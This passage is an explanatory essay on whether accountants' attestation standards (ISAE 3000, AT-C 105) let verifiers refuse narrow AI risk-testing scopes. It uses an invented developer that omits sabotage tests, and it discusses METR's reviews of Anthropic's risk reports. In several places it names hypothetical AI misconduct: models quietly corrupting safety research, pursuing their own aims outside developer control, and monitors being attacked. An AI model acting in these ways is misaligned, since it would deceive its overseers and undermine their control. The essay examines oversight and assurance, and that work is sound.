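# Can Verifiers Use the Suitable-Criteria Test in Attestation Standards to Refuse a Narrow AI Testing Scope?

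## How attestation works and how it could apply to AI testing

Attestation is a form of assurance in which one party measures something, often its own performance, and an independent professional examines the result and reports on whether other people can rely on it. Auditors of company accounts do a version of this every year. Accountants also do it for sustainability reports, statements that a company has complied with a law, and claims that a programme gave value for money. The main international rules for such work, other than audits of accounts, are in *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), issued by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). The US counterpart is AT-C section 105, issued by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants.

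Under both sets of rules, the practitioner (the standards' word for the independent person or firm) must establish that certain preconditions hold before accepting an engagement. One precondition is that the criteria for judging the subject are suitable. In ISAE 3000, suitability includes relevance, completeness, reliability, neutrality and understandability. If the criteria aren't suitable and the client won't change them, the practitioner must decline the engagement unless the law requires them to accept it.

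Developers of frontier models, the most capable AI systems, test them for dangerous abilities and publish the results, and outsiders have begun to check that work. Suppose a developer writes a testing plan that covers biological weapons and cyberattacks but omits a major threat, such as the model sabotaging the company's safety research. The developer runs the tests and asks an outsider to attest to the results. Does the rule on suitable criteria allow or require the outsider to refuse because of the gap?

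### Who does what

Suppose a developer's staff test whether its new model could help a novice make a biological weapon. The developer writes a risk report concluding that the danger is low, then hires an outside firm to report on that conclusion. ISAE 3000 defines five roles for the people involved.

| Role | What the role involves | In the AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible party | Answers for the thing under measurement | The developer, which built the model |
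| Measurer or evaluator | Applies the criteria and produces the result | The developer's own testing team |
| Engaging party | Hires the practitioner and agrees the terms | The developer, which signs the contract |
| Practitioner | Gathers evidence and gives a conclusion | The outside firm |
| Intended users | Rely on the practitioner's report | Regulators, large customers, insurers, the public |

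The developer fills the first three roles. The IAASB notes that in many attestation engagements the responsible party also measures the subject matter and hires the practitioner. But the engaging party can also be a legislature, the intended users or another third party. This choice matters a good deal for AI testing because whoever hires the practitioner negotiates the terms.

ISAE 3000 requires at least three parties: a responsible party, a practitioner, and intended users other than the responsible party. A check that a developer commissions only for its own reassurance therefore doesn't meet the definition of an assurance engagement. When a report is public, the practitioner may limit the intended users to major stakeholders with significant interests in common. The developer's testing team also needs a reasonable basis for what it reports, and it cannot rely on the practitioner's later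 work instead of proper internal checks.

In attestation, the underlying subject matter is what somebody measures, in this case the model's ability to help make a biological weapon. The subject matter information is the outcome of that measurement, here the risk report and its conclusion. The criteria are what the IAASB defines as the benchmarks for measuring or evaluating the subject matter. They include the scoring method, the threshold above which a result counts as dangerous, and rules about what to disclose. Arguably, they also include the list of threats to test for. This use of "benchmark" differs from the one in AI, where it means a set of test questions.

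Different criteria can produce different results for the same subject. The IAASB gives the example of customer satisfaction, which one company might measure by the number of complaints resolved to the customer's acknowledged satisfaction and another by the number of repeat purchases within three months. In a report on third-party assessment, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, advises reviewers of cybersecurity tests to ask whether "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model searches for hidden data on a practice system, measure real offensive ability or only skill at puzzles. Two developers could likewise report very different levels of danger for the same model if one used these exercises and the other used attacks on realistic networks.

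The practitioner's conclusion is always relative to the criteria. Under ISAE 3000, a misstatement is a difference between what the developer reports and what a proper application of the criteria would have produced. An omission counts as a misstatement only if the criteria call for the missing information. So if the criteria do not cover sabotage, a risk report that leaves it out contains no misstatement on that account. A practitioner who objects to the gap has to challenge the criteria themselves, and should do so before accepting the engagement. ISAE 3000 also requires the practitioner to determine again, while planning the work, whether the criteria are suitable. If they are not, the practitioner must consider withdrawing, and one who continues must give a qualified or adverse conclusion or decline to give any.

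### Attestation, direct engagements and levels of assurance

In an attestation engagement, someone other than the practitioner measures the subject, while in a direct engagement the practitioner measures it and presents the result in or alongside its own report. An outside laboratory that runs its own biological tests on a model and publishes the scores is close to doing a direct engagement, and it will usually have more say over what it looks for than a practitioner in an attestation engagement. The IAASB wrote ISAE 3000 for attestation, though practitioners may adapt it for direct engagements. The standard does not cover agreed-upon procedures, in which the practitioner carries out steps the client has agreed to and reports the factual findings without drawing a conclusion.

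Practitioners can give two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner gathers enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then gives a positive opinion. Some risk remains because practitioners test samples and most evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. For limited assurance, the practitioner does less work, accepts more risk, and gives a weaker conclusion, which states only whether anything has come to the practitioner's attention that suggests a material misstatement. In the AI example, a practitioner aiming for reasonable assurance might re-run a sample of the developer's tests and examine how its staff control the scoring. For limited assurance, the practitioner might rely on interviews and a comparison of the new scores with those of earlier models.

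A practitioner giving limited assurance must expect it to raise users' confidence to a degree that is "clearly more than inconsequential". The IAASB adds that users need more assurance for it to be meaningful when a wrong conclusion would have worse consequences. For threats that could kill many people, that guidance points towards reasonable assurance, which is difficult to provide because the evidence on such threats is often thin. A developer cannot get round unsuitable criteria by asking for limited assurance instead, because criteria that are unsuitable for reasonable assurance are also unsuitable for limited assurance.

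Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a different scale for AI, with four AI Assurance Levels. They place the best current practice at level 1, recommend level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers, and consider levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible. Their scale combines the strength of assurance with the breadth of the audit, which ISAE 3000 keeps separate. As the levels rise, the auditor relies less on what the company provides and moves from assessing mainly the properties of one system to examining more of the company's systems, processes and risks. Under ISAE 3000, by contrast, a practitioner could give reasonable assurance, the stronger kind, on a very narrow subject.

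### AI testing at the end of 2026

In the arrangement considered here, the developer chooses and runs the tests and an outsider verifies the result. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "confirmation" and distinguishes it from work in which outsiders bring their own methods. Confirmation can mean re-running the developer's tests, reviewing whether their design measures what it should, or checking the whole argument from test results to the claim that a model is safe. A review of test design may well find gaps in coverage, but the reviewer is still working within the developer's framework.

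The closest thing to attestation in current practice is a series of reviews by METR of the risk reports written by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. METR is a nonprofit that studies advanced AI agents and whether their developers can keep control of them. For the first review, in October 2025, it used internal Anthropic documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support the conclusion that there was very little catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models automating research and development. METR had much deeper access for its November review. That *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but judged it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's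 early warning threshold.

So an outsider can work from a developer's own report and still disagree with it in public. But each of these reviews started from a report Anthropic had written, and the terms varied. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked from the company's internal report alone, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. For the November review, Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose any redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material.

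Much other outside work is closer to a direct engagement. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models to assess the risk of misbehaviour by AI agents inside the companies. METR's *Updates* also list pre-release model evaluations, and exercises in which staff spent three weeks attacking a developer's internal monitoring systems. Other evaluators also test models before release, sometimes with little time. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that Apollo Research, a private evaluator, and the UK government's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A week leaves little time to design tests for a threat that the developer had not thought of.

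Developers still largely choose the scope of assessments. Brundage and colleagues found that assessors usually get access to non-public information through bespoke contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the resulting assessments. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, describes the arrangement in similar but more favorable terms, saying that companies bring in assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful results.

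In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access" and named the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture as further evaluators. It also noted that Anthropic had signed a White House accord whose signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. An evaluator with such access is much better placed to notice a threat that the tests omit, but may not be able to insist that the developer test for it. The American arrangements remain voluntary, and *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) described an open contest over who would become the evaluators, with the White House preferring that the industry find ways to police itself.

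Cotra (2026), writing in a personal capacity while on METR's staff, worried in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Cotra's reasons are that companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone can cleanly verify or falsify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI systems. In accountants' terms, Cotra's complaint is that neither the subject matter information nor the criteria are yet fit for attestation. If that is right, verifiers face these problems before they even consider which threats a testing plan leaves out.

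### Whom the standards bind

ISAE 3000 is a professional standard that binds accountants who take on assurance work where their profession has adopted it. The people doing the work must follow the international ethics code for accountants, including its rules on independence, or requirements at least as demanding. Their firm must have a system of quality control that meets a comparable standard. The IAASB allows competent practitioners who are not accountants to use ISAE 3000, but anyone who claims compliance must have met its requirements, including those on ethics and quality control. The person in charge also needs skill in assurance, gained through extensive training and practice, as well as knowledge of the subject.

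An AI evaluator would find some of the independence requirements hard to meet. Under the accountants' code, fees, family and personal relationships, and recent employment with the client all bear on independence. Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR's people would probably have to recuse themselves under such rules, and quoted METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Curi reported that an Anthropic employee had recently moved to METR, which is the kind of move the rule on recent employment is meant to address. METR compares better on funding. It relies mainly on donations and has not accepted funding from AI companies, though it does use substantial free access to their models, whereas an accounting firm normally takes its fee from the company it examines. METR also has a conflict-of-interest policy,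 but ISAE 3000 calls for professional requirements, or requirements in law or regulation, and an organisation's own policy is arguably neither.

METR's account of its own work names no attestation standard. METR once published a clarification that nobody should think it had "audited" GPT-4 or Claude. It described its early work on those models as informal pilots or research collaborations under non-disclosure agreements, with no right to tell outsiders what it had found. METR reports contributing to two standards, STREAM and AEF-1, but these deal with the methods and conditions of evaluations, not attestation. METR has, however, undergone formal attestation itself. In its *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025), a service auditor examined METR's description of its own evaluation platform against published criteria.

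Apollo Research and the government institutes are probably in the same position, judging by their work. They test models themselves, and they can do that without claiming to follow ISAE 3000. A government institute may have duties under its own country's laws, but those duties don't come from the accountancy profession.

An accounting firm would therefore have to apply the suitable-criteria test before accepting an attestation engagement on an AI developer's risk report. METR or Apollo could accept or refuse a narrow testing plan for any reason. They might adopt the test as a model, or a developer, customer or regulator might write it into their terms.

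## What the standards require of suitable criteria

An accounting firm working under ISAE 3000 must judge a developer's criteria twice. Paragraph 24(b)(ii) requires the firm, before it accepts the engagement, to determine whether the criteria it expects the developer to apply are "suitable for the engagement circumstances", which includes having all five required qualities. The firm bases this judgment on preliminary knowledge of the engagement and discussion with the parties. Paragraph 41 repeats the test during planning. By then the firm may have the full testing plan instead of a summary, and it must judge the actual criteria.

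These paragraph numbers come from the 2013 issue and are the same in the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *Assurance Engagements other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (2015), a national edition of ISAE 3000 that the Institute updated in July 2022. The guidance on accepting engagements runs from A35 to A59 in both versions. Some later paragraphs have moved by one or more places, so citations to the second half of the 2013 text need checking.

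The defined term "engagement circumstances" includes the terms of the engagement, the level of assurance, the nature of the subject, the information needs of the intended users, and relevant characteristics of the developer. A firm must therefore judge a testing plan against these circumstances, and the same plan could be suitable for a report to one corporate customer but not for a report to the public.

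Paragraph A45 defines the five qualities. The letter A marks explanatory material, which does not impose requirements itself but which practitioners must understand to apply the requirements properly. A practitioner therefore could not ignore A45 and define "completeness" differently. A firm also could not easily waive the test for a client in a hurry. ISAE 3000 allows departures from a requirement in exceptional circumstances, but the IAASB expects these only where the requirement is for a specific procedure that would not achieve its aim. Deciding whether criteria are suitable is a judgment, and it is hard to see how it could count as a procedure of that kind.

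### The five qualities

Relevant criteria produce information that helps the intended users make decisions. For example, a developer might measure how much further people with no biology training get with hazardous laboratory work when using the model than when using only a search engine. That criterion would probably be relevant, because a regulator could use the result to decide whether to demand stronger safeguards. A score on a university biology exam would probably tell the regulator little about the same danger, because a model can know a great deal of biology without being able to coach a novice through a procedure.

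Criteria are complete when the information prepared under them omits no relevant factor that could reasonably be expected to affect decisions the intended users make based on that information. Nobody has to prove that an omitted factor would change a decision. Complete criteria also cover presentation and disclosure where relevant. For cyberattacks, a developer's criteria might pass if they required results with the model's safeguards on and off, along with the tools and computing budget the model had during the tests. They would fail if they counted only how often the released model refused harmful requests and left out how often testers got past the refusals, which a bank would want to know before giving the model access to its systems. The case for refusing a plan that omits a major threat rests mainly on completeness.

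Under A45, criteria are reliable if different practitioners who use them in similar circumstances get reasonably consistent results. Criteria that fix the tasks, the number of attempts at each and the scoring key should pass. An instruction to keep testing until the team is satisfied that the model poses no serious risk would fail, because two teams could stop at very different points. Criteria can be reliable in this sense without being accurate. Two firms could give a model the same biology exam, mark it the same way and report the same score, but the exam would still be a poor guide to whether the model can help a novice make a weapon.

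Neutral criteria produce information that is "free from bias as appropriate in the engagement circumstances". A developer could meet this requirement by fixing the danger threshold before testing and counting every run. Its criteria would fail if they let staff discard faulty runs after seeing the scores, and staff looked for faults only when a score was alarmingly high. This would lower the reported danger even if the staff acted in good faith. A list of threats can also be biased if the developer includes only those on which its model looks safe.

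Users must also be able to understand the result. Criteria might require the developer to report how many stages of a simulated attack the model completed without help, and to explain what each stage involves. Most corporate customers could understand a result of six stages out of twenty. They could not interpret a "risk index of 0.4" if the criteria did not require the developer to explain the scale. Suitability again depends on the intended users, so a technical measure might be suitable in a report to a government security agency but not in a report to the public.

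A separate precondition, in paragraph 24(b)(iii), is that the criteria will be available to the intended users. The developer can publish them or set them out in its risk report, or the practitioner can set them out in the assurance report. Some criteria need no explanation, such as measuring time in hours and minutes. This precondition could cause problems for AI testing because developers have good reasons to keep parts of their biological tests secret. ISAE 3000 allows criteria that are available only to the intended users, such as the terms of a contract. The practitioner must then alert readers to this restriction in the assurance report, and may add that the report is solely for specific users. A developer could therefore show confidential criteria to a regulator and obtain a report for that regulator, but it could not properly offer the same report to the public as assurance while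 keeping the criteria secret.

### How much is left to judgment

Under A46, vague descriptions of expectations and judgments of an individual's experiences are not suitable criteria. A promise to "test for severe risks where appropriate" would fail because nobody could tell which risks it covered. A senior researcher's impression that a model is harmless would also fail, even if it came from months of using the model.

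AT section 101, an older US attestation standard, covers vagueness in more detail. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the firms that audit US listed companies, still includes its text in its own standards as *Attest Engagements*. Under paragraph .29, practitioners should not perform an engagement when the criteria are so subjective or vague that people competent in the measurement cannot ordinarily obtain reasonably consistent results with them. Criteria can therefore be suitable even if a layperson would struggle to apply them. The same paragraph says that practitioners will not always reach the same conclusion, because these evaluations often require considerable professional judgment. One firm could therefore refuse a testing plan that another accepts, even if both apply the test in good faith.

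A47 also leaves the relative importance of the five qualities to professional judgment. A firm might give consistent measurement more weight than plain language in a report for a technical regulator, and do the reverse in a report for the public. But paragraph 24 requires the criteria to exhibit all five qualities. The natural reading is that judgment governs how much of each quality the circumstances call for, and that strength in one does not excuse the absence of another. On that reading, a firm could not justify a narrow plan that lacks completeness by arguing that reliability matters more and that the plan is very reliable. AT 101 is more explicit that every attribute is required, since under paragraph .24 suitable criteria "must have each" of those it lists.

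A47 adds that criteria can be suitable in some circumstances and unsuitable in others. Its example is that reporting to a government or regulator may require a particular set of criteria that does not suit a broader group of users. A government institute that already tests AI models for biological risk, for instance, might want a developer's report to cover only cyberattacks, and criteria limited to cyberattacks could serve it well. An insurer that received the same report would have no other source on biological risk and might wrongly assume the report covered it.

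The PCAOB text has a stricter provision for criteria that only some people can be expected to understand. Its example is a lease agreement that calculates certain payments with its own formula, one that outsiders would probably misinterpret. If the practitioner decides that criteria are appropriate only for a limited number of parties, paragraph .31 directs the practitioner to restrict the report to those who helped establish the criteria or can be presumed to understand them. A developer that negotiated its threat list with one large customer would be in much the same position as the parties to the lease.

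A practitioner cannot call criteria unsuitable merely because it would have chosen different ones. Under paragraph .28 of AT 101, more than one set of criteria may be suitable for the same subject, and the IAASB illustrates this with the example of customer satisfaction. A firm that prefers attacks on realistic networks to puzzle-style hacking exercises therefore needs a reason to think that the exercises lack one of the required qualities. It usually has stronger grounds to object when the criteria omit a threat than when it disputes the testing method, because the omission leaves the user with no information about that threat.

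All this assumes that the practitioner knows enough about AI to judge whether criteria are suitable. Few accountants could tell unaided whether a list of threats is complete. AT 101 lets a practitioner rely partly on specialists, provided the practitioner knows enough to explain the objectives of the work to them and evaluate whether they met those objectives. ISAE 3000 likewise requires the team as a whole to be competent, while the partner in charge accepts responsibility for the conclusion. An accounting firm could hire biosecurity and AI researchers to review a testing plan, but the firm itself would still have to judge whether the criteria are suitable.

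### Established and specifically developed criteria

The amount of work the practitioner must do depends partly on where the criteria come from. Paragraph A48 lists six possible sources: law or regulation, recognised bodies of experts that follow a transparent due process, groups that develop criteria together without such a process, scholarly publications, proprietary products, and criteria designed for the specific engagement.

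Criteria from law, or from a recognised expert body with a transparent process, can qualify as established criteria. Under A49 the practitioner presumes that they are suitable unless something indicates otherwise, but an expert body's criteria must first be relevant to the intended users' information needs. In the older US text, due process includes publishing the proposed criteria for public comment, and paragraph .26 groups industry associations that skip such steps with clients who write their own criteria. If several AI developers privately agreed on a list of threats, the practitioner would not presume that it was suitable, however expert the people who wrote it.

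The presumption could help or hinder a verifier who wants to refuse a narrow plan. Suppose a law listed biological weapons, cyberattacks and sabotage of safety research as the threats that a risk report must cover. A developer whose plan left out sabotage would be departing from established criteria, and the verifier could point to the statute instead of defending its own view of which threats matter. If the law listed only biological weapons and cyberattacks, a plan that followed it would be presumed suitable unless the verifier had some indication that the list did not suit these particular users. Evidence that models had recently begun to interfere with safety research might be enough, but the verifier would have to find that evidence and argue from it, and many firms would probably prefer to rely on the statute.

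US standards have sometimes gone further than a presumption. Under AT 101, criteria from a body that the AICPA's governing council has designated are suitable by definition. The AICPA's *Attest Engagements*, its version of AT 101 as it stood in 2016, gives the Trust Services criteria as an example of suitable criteria. Practitioners use these to report on the security, availability or processing integrity of a computer system, or on the confidentiality or privacy of the information in it. An AI developer could properly obtain a report on the security of its systems using these criteria. They would not be suitable for a report on whether its model can help someone make a weapon, because they do not address that subject.

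A developer's own testing plan would normally count as specifically developed criteria, which are not presumed suitable. Under A50, such criteria are also unsuitable if they result in subject matter information, or an assurance report, that misleads the intended users. A practitioner must therefore consider whether its own report would mislead them, as well as the developer's. For example, if a developer tests for biological weapons and cyberattacks and calls the result an assessment of "catastrophic risk", every figure might be correct, but a reader could still believe that someone had checked for sabotage. Naming the two threats in the title would remove much of this danger, although it would not help people who saw only a press release.

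A50 also calls it desirable for the intended users or the engaging party to acknowledge that specifically developed criteria suit the users' purposes. This is weak protection when the developer is the engaging party, because the developer would be vouching for its own plan on the users' behalf. An acknowledgment from a regulator or a group of large customers would be much stronger protection. Without any acknowledgment, the practitioner may need to do more work on suitability and tell readers more about the criteria, but A50 does not require the practitioner to refuse for that reason alone.

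Particular users may also agree on their own criteria where established ones exist. The practitioner's report must then alert readers that the criteria have a special purpose and that the information may not suit other purposes. The IAASB gives the example of internal control, which has several recognised frameworks, though a financial supervisor might want something more detailed. Because this example involves users who want more detail than the established criteria provide, it gives little support to a developer that wants to cover fewer threats than an established list, unless the users themselves have agreed to the narrower scope.

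### The American wording and its origins

AT-C section 105, the current US standard, lists four qualities instead of five. *Defining Suitable Criteria in an Audit Engagement* (Colby, 2020) summarises them for a US accounting firm's clients: criteria must be relevant to the subject matter, objective, measurable and complete. The list goes back to an earlier AICPA standard, SSAE No. 10, which took effect in June 2001 and is the main source of AT 101. The Journal of Accountancy advised practitioners at the time to decline an engagement if the client's criteria lacked these attributes.

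The table compares the international definitions with those in AT 101.

| ISAE 3000, paragraph A45 | AT 101, paragraph .24 |
|---|---|
| Relevance: the resulting information assists users' decisions | Relevance: the criteria are relevant to the subject matter |
| Completeness: the information omits no relevant factor that could reasonably affect users' decisions | Completeness: the criteria omit no relevant factor that would alter a conclusion about the subject matter |
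| Reliability: different practitioners can measure or evaluate the subject with reasonable consistency | Measurability: the criteria permit reasonably consistent measurements, qualitative or quantitative |
| Neutrality: the information is free from bias, as appropriate in the circumstances | Objectivity: the criteria are free from bias |
| Understandability: users can understand the information | No separate attribute, though paragraph .31 restricts reports whose criteria outsiders would misunderstand |

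Reliability and measurability are close to synonyms, as are neutrality and objectivity. The definitions of completeness differ more, which matters for a narrow testing plan. Under AT 101, the missing factor must be one that *would* alter a conclusion about the subject matter. A developer could define the subject as its model's biological and cyber capabilities and argue that no fact about sabotage would alter a conclusion about those. Under A45, the practitioner must also consider what decisions users will base on the report. If customers will use it to decide whether the model is safe to deploy, omitting sabotage could well affect their decisions even though the developer defined the subject narrowly.

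There is reason to read AT-C 105 in line with the international standard, ISAE 3000. The Journal of Accountancy (2016) reported that AT-C 105 was based on ISAE 3000, as part of a general strategy of convergence with the IAASB's standards, and replaced the older text for reports dated on or after May 1, 2017. SSAE No. 21 later amended AT-C 105, mainly to introduce new terminology, according to the Journal of Accountancy. But American practitioners don't always describe completeness in terms of users. In Colby's summary, criteria are complete if they omit no relevant factors "in relation to the audit objectives". Narrow criteria can meet this test if the client sets narrow objectives. The summary is guidance for clients, not the text of the standard, so a firm that relied on it to accept a plan with an obvious gap would be taking a risk.

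The two versions of AT 101 also differ in how they state the practitioner's duty. In the PCAOB version, the practitioner "shall perform the engagement only if" there is reason to believe that the subject can be evaluated against suitable and available criteria. The AICPA reworded its version, effective December 2006, so that the practitioner "must have reason to believe" the same thing. The change makes little practical difference, since a practitioner who lacks that belief cannot comply with either version. Both are arguably less demanding than ISAE 3000, which requires the practitioner to determine whether the criteria are suitable.

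Under paragraph .27 of AT 101, the responsible party or the client selects the criteria, and the client determines that they are appropriate for its purposes. The practitioner must still evaluate criteria that a client has written, which is a separate requirement under paragraph .26. A developer can therefore choose the scope, but the verifier still decides whether to attest to it.

### The AICPA's 2026 proposals

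On February 26, 2026, the AICPA's Auditing Standards Board published an exposure draft for public comment that would revise AT-C 105 and the standards for examinations and reviews. These are the US names for reasonable and limited assurance engagements. The draft also contains two new standards on sustainability information. In the Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed attestation changes*, AICPA staff explained that practitioners had been borrowing guidance from the auditing standards to fill gaps in the attestation standards, which could lead to inappropriate differences in practice.

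The proposals probably leave the suitability test much as it is. The Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed revisions to examination and review engagements in the attestation standards* gives the staff's account of the most significant changes, which covers evidence, the assessment of risks and limits on the practitioner's work in reviews but does not mention the criteria test. The AICPA's *Response Template for Exposure Draft of Proposed SSAE* (2026) includes two specific questions about AT-C 105, one on the difference between a firm's resources and its sources of evidence and one on where to put the rules on documentation, and a third inviting any other observations. If the board had planned to change what counts as suitable criteria, it would very likely have asked about it. The wording may still change in smaller ways, which practitioners can check in the draft of AT-C 105 marked against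 the existing text in the AICPA's *Supplementary Files to Proposed SSAE Sustainability Information* (2026).

The US Government Accountability Office, which sets auditing standards for government bodies, commented on June 30. Its only point under the open question on AT-C 105 concerned a footnote (GAO, 2026). The footnote cites two paragraphs in the standard on agreed-upon procedures for a requirement to restrict the report when criteria are available only to specified parties, but those paragraphs contain no such requirement. The point concerns the availability of criteria, not their suitability, though it could affect a developer that shared its threat list only with selected customers and asked for agreed-upon procedures instead of an opinion.

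GAO was more worried about withdrawal. The draft would replace "when possible under applicable law or regulation" with "when practicable" in some places, and GAO thought this could confuse government auditors about when they may leave an engagement. The accounting firm RSM, in its answers on the AICPA template, also asked the board to clarify the difference. It proposed guidance defining "possible" as able to be done regardless of cost, and "practicable" as feasible with the time, budget and technology available. If the board adopted that reading, a firm that discovered a serious gap in a developer's criteria halfway through its work might find it easier to justify staying on.

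If the board issues the final standard by June 30, 2027, the new rules will apply to engagements beginning on or after June 15, 2029. Until then, the existing AT-C 105 will govern attestation on AI risk reports in the United States, except where a firm adopts the revised standards early. GAO found no significant problem with the 2029 date, and RSM strongly supported it. The comment period closed on June 30, 2026. The AICPA's *Summary of comments on proposed SSAEs on attest and sustainability* (2026), posted three weeks later, lists 23 respondents, including the four largest accounting firms and the national association of state accountancy boards.

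## Four ways a narrow testing scope can enter an engagement

Larkfield, an invented AI developer, tests whether its new model could help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a serious cyberattack. It does not test for autonomous action, in which a model pursues its own aims outside its developer's control, or for sabotage, such as a model quietly corrupting the company's safety research. Larkfield then asks an accounting firm for an attestation report under ISAE 3000.

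ISAE 3000 has no general rule against narrow scopes. If the firm thinks this one is too narrow, its grounds for objecting depend on what Larkfield claims and what it asks the firm to do.

| Version | What Larkfield does | What is narrow | Main provisions of ISAE 3000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad claim | Claims that the model poses no severe risk, and judges this by its two-threat list | The criteria | 24(b)(ii) and A45(b), on completeness |
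| Narrow claim | Claims only that the model passed biological and cyber tests | The underlying subject matter | 24(b)(i), A36 and A44, on reporting on part of a subject |
| Partial assurance | Reports on four threats but asks for assurance on two | The part of the report that the firm examines | 24(b)(vi) and A56, on rational purpose |
| Withheld evidence | Claims broadly but bars the firm from certain evidence | The firm's own work | 26, on limits that the client imposes |

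Of these provisions, only paragraphs 24 and 26 impose requirements; A44 and A56 suggest matters a practitioner may consider. A firm therefore has more freedom to accept a narrow claim or partial assurance than incomplete criteria or a serious restriction on its evidence.

These provisions are still in force in December 2026. The IAASB (2026) has amended ISAE 3000 for engagements beginning on or after December 15, but the amendments come from a project on using external experts. They could affect a firm that hires biosecurity specialists, but probably not its decision about scope. A separate standard, ISSA 5000, covers assurance on sustainability information for periods beginning on or after the same date (IAASB, 2025). A report on what an AI model can do would not normally count as sustainability information, so ISAE 3000 would still govern Larkfield's engagement.

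### A broad claim judged by a short list

Suppose Larkfield's risk report concludes that the model "poses no severe risk" because Larkfield treats the risk as low if the model stays below a set threshold in the biological tests and another in the cyber tests. Larkfield uses this rule to turn test scores into a verdict on severe risk. The list of two threats is part of the rule, so it is part of the criteria.

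The firm must then decide whether the criteria are complete, meaning that the report leaves out nothing that could reasonably affect its users' decisions. A customer who plans to let the model run software systems unattended would probably want to know that nobody had tested it for sabotage. If the firm agrees, and Larkfield will neither add the missing threats nor change its claim, the firm cannot accept the engagement under ISAE 3000.

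The narrower American definition in AT 101 would probably lead to the same result, because good evidence of sabotage would change a conclusion about severe risk.

### Whether a threat list is a criterion at all

Larkfield's lawyers could object that this misclassifies the list of threats. Criteria are benchmarks, which suggests thresholds and scoring methods, whereas the list identifies what to measure and so defines the subject matter. On this view, Larkfield's subject matter is biological and cyber misuse, its criteria are complete if they cover those two threats properly, and sabotage is a different subject that Larkfield has not asked anyone to examine.

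If the objection is right, it removes most of the case for refusal. The firm would still have to decide whether the subject matter was appropriate, but under paragraph A40 "appropriate" mainly means identifiable and consistently measurable. Biological and cyber misuse would pass more easily than "severe risk", because they are better defined.

South African guidance gives the objection some support. *Sustainability Assurance Engagements* (2018), a practice statement from the country's audit regulator, the Independent Regulatory Board for Auditors (IRBA), is meant to help practitioners apply ISAE 3000 to sustainability reports. In it, "scoping criteria" determine which indicators and disclosures a company uses to evaluate its performance and which of them it submits for assurance, while "measurement or evaluation criteria" are the methods for measuring each one. The IRBA suggests considering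 scoping criteria under rational purpose and measurement criteria under the suitability test. Larkfield's threat list looks like a scoping criterion, so on this approach the firm would judge it mainly under rational purpose, where the firm has more discretion.

But the same statement also supports applying the suitability test to scoping criteria. The IRBA explains that the word "criteria" covers both kinds unless it specifies otherwise. Its chapter on suitability repeats the ISAE 3000 definition of completeness without exempting scoping criteria. The statement also adds no requirements to ISAE 3000 and creates no exemptions from it, so if a threat list falls under paragraph 24(b)(ii), the statement cannot exempt it.

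An example in the IAASB's *Non-Authoritative Guidance on Applying ISAE 3000 (Revised)* is better evidence against the objection. A mining company reports on how well it supports the United Nations Sustainable Development Goals, but leaves out the goals on poverty, hunger and life below water. Companies do not have to report on every goal, but if this one reports on goals where it has done good and omits those where it has done harm, the IAASB considers that this may call into question whether the criteria are suitable, for example whether they are neutral. A practitioner who knew that the mines might be polluting watercourses could ask why the company had left out life below water.

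The IAASB therefore accepts that a company's choice of topics can make its criteria unsuitable. But the example does not settle Larkfield's case, because the guidance is not binding and mentions neutrality, not completeness. The mining company had also selected the topics that made it look good, while Larkfield might have left out sabotage only because it had no good test for it.

The best reply to the objection is that the same list can be either a criterion or a definition of the subject, depending on how the claim is worded. The IRBA's analysis divides sustainability performance into parts, including social performance, which it divides further into parts such as customer satisfaction. Customer satisfaction is one aspect of the subject if a company reports on its social performance, but it is the whole subject if the company reports only on customer satisfaction. Similarly, if Larkfield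 makes a claim about severe AI risk as a whole, its decision to look only at biological and cyber misuse is a decision about how to evaluate that risk, but if it makes a claim only about biological and cyber misuse, those threats are the subject.

Larkfield could try to keep the broad wording by adding a definition: "In this report, severe risk means biological or cyber misuse above our thresholds." The claim would then formally match the list, but the firm would have to consider whether the intended users would read "severe risk" that way. A regulator that had agreed to the definition would, but members of the public probably wouldn't. Specifically developed criteria are unsuitable if they produce a report that misleads its users.

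Or Larkfield could claim that the model poses no severe risk "in terms of the Larkfield threat list". ISAE 3000 gives this wording some support, since it includes a sample statement that a company's internal control operated effectively "in terms of XYZ criteria". But ISAE 3000 also requires the practitioner to identify the criteria in the assurance report and to determine that they are suitable, and naming an incomplete list meets only the first requirement.

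The reply lets Larkfield choose its wording and so, to some extent, which test it faces. But to avoid the completeness test, Larkfield has to give up the statement that the model poses no severe risk, which may be the one its customers most want an outsider to support.

### A narrow claim

Suppose Larkfield does give it up. In its new report, Larkfield claims only that the model stayed below the company's thresholds in biological and cyber tests. The criteria could well be complete for that claim, so the firm has to consider whether it may report on such a small part of the risk.

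A36 allows a practitioner to perform an engagement on one aspect of a subject "in its own right" if suitable criteria are available for that aspect but not for the whole subject. The assurance report may then need to make clear that it does not cover the whole original subject. Larkfield could argue that there are accepted ways to test for biological and cyber misuse but none for sabotage, and that an opinion on two threats is more useful than no opinion.

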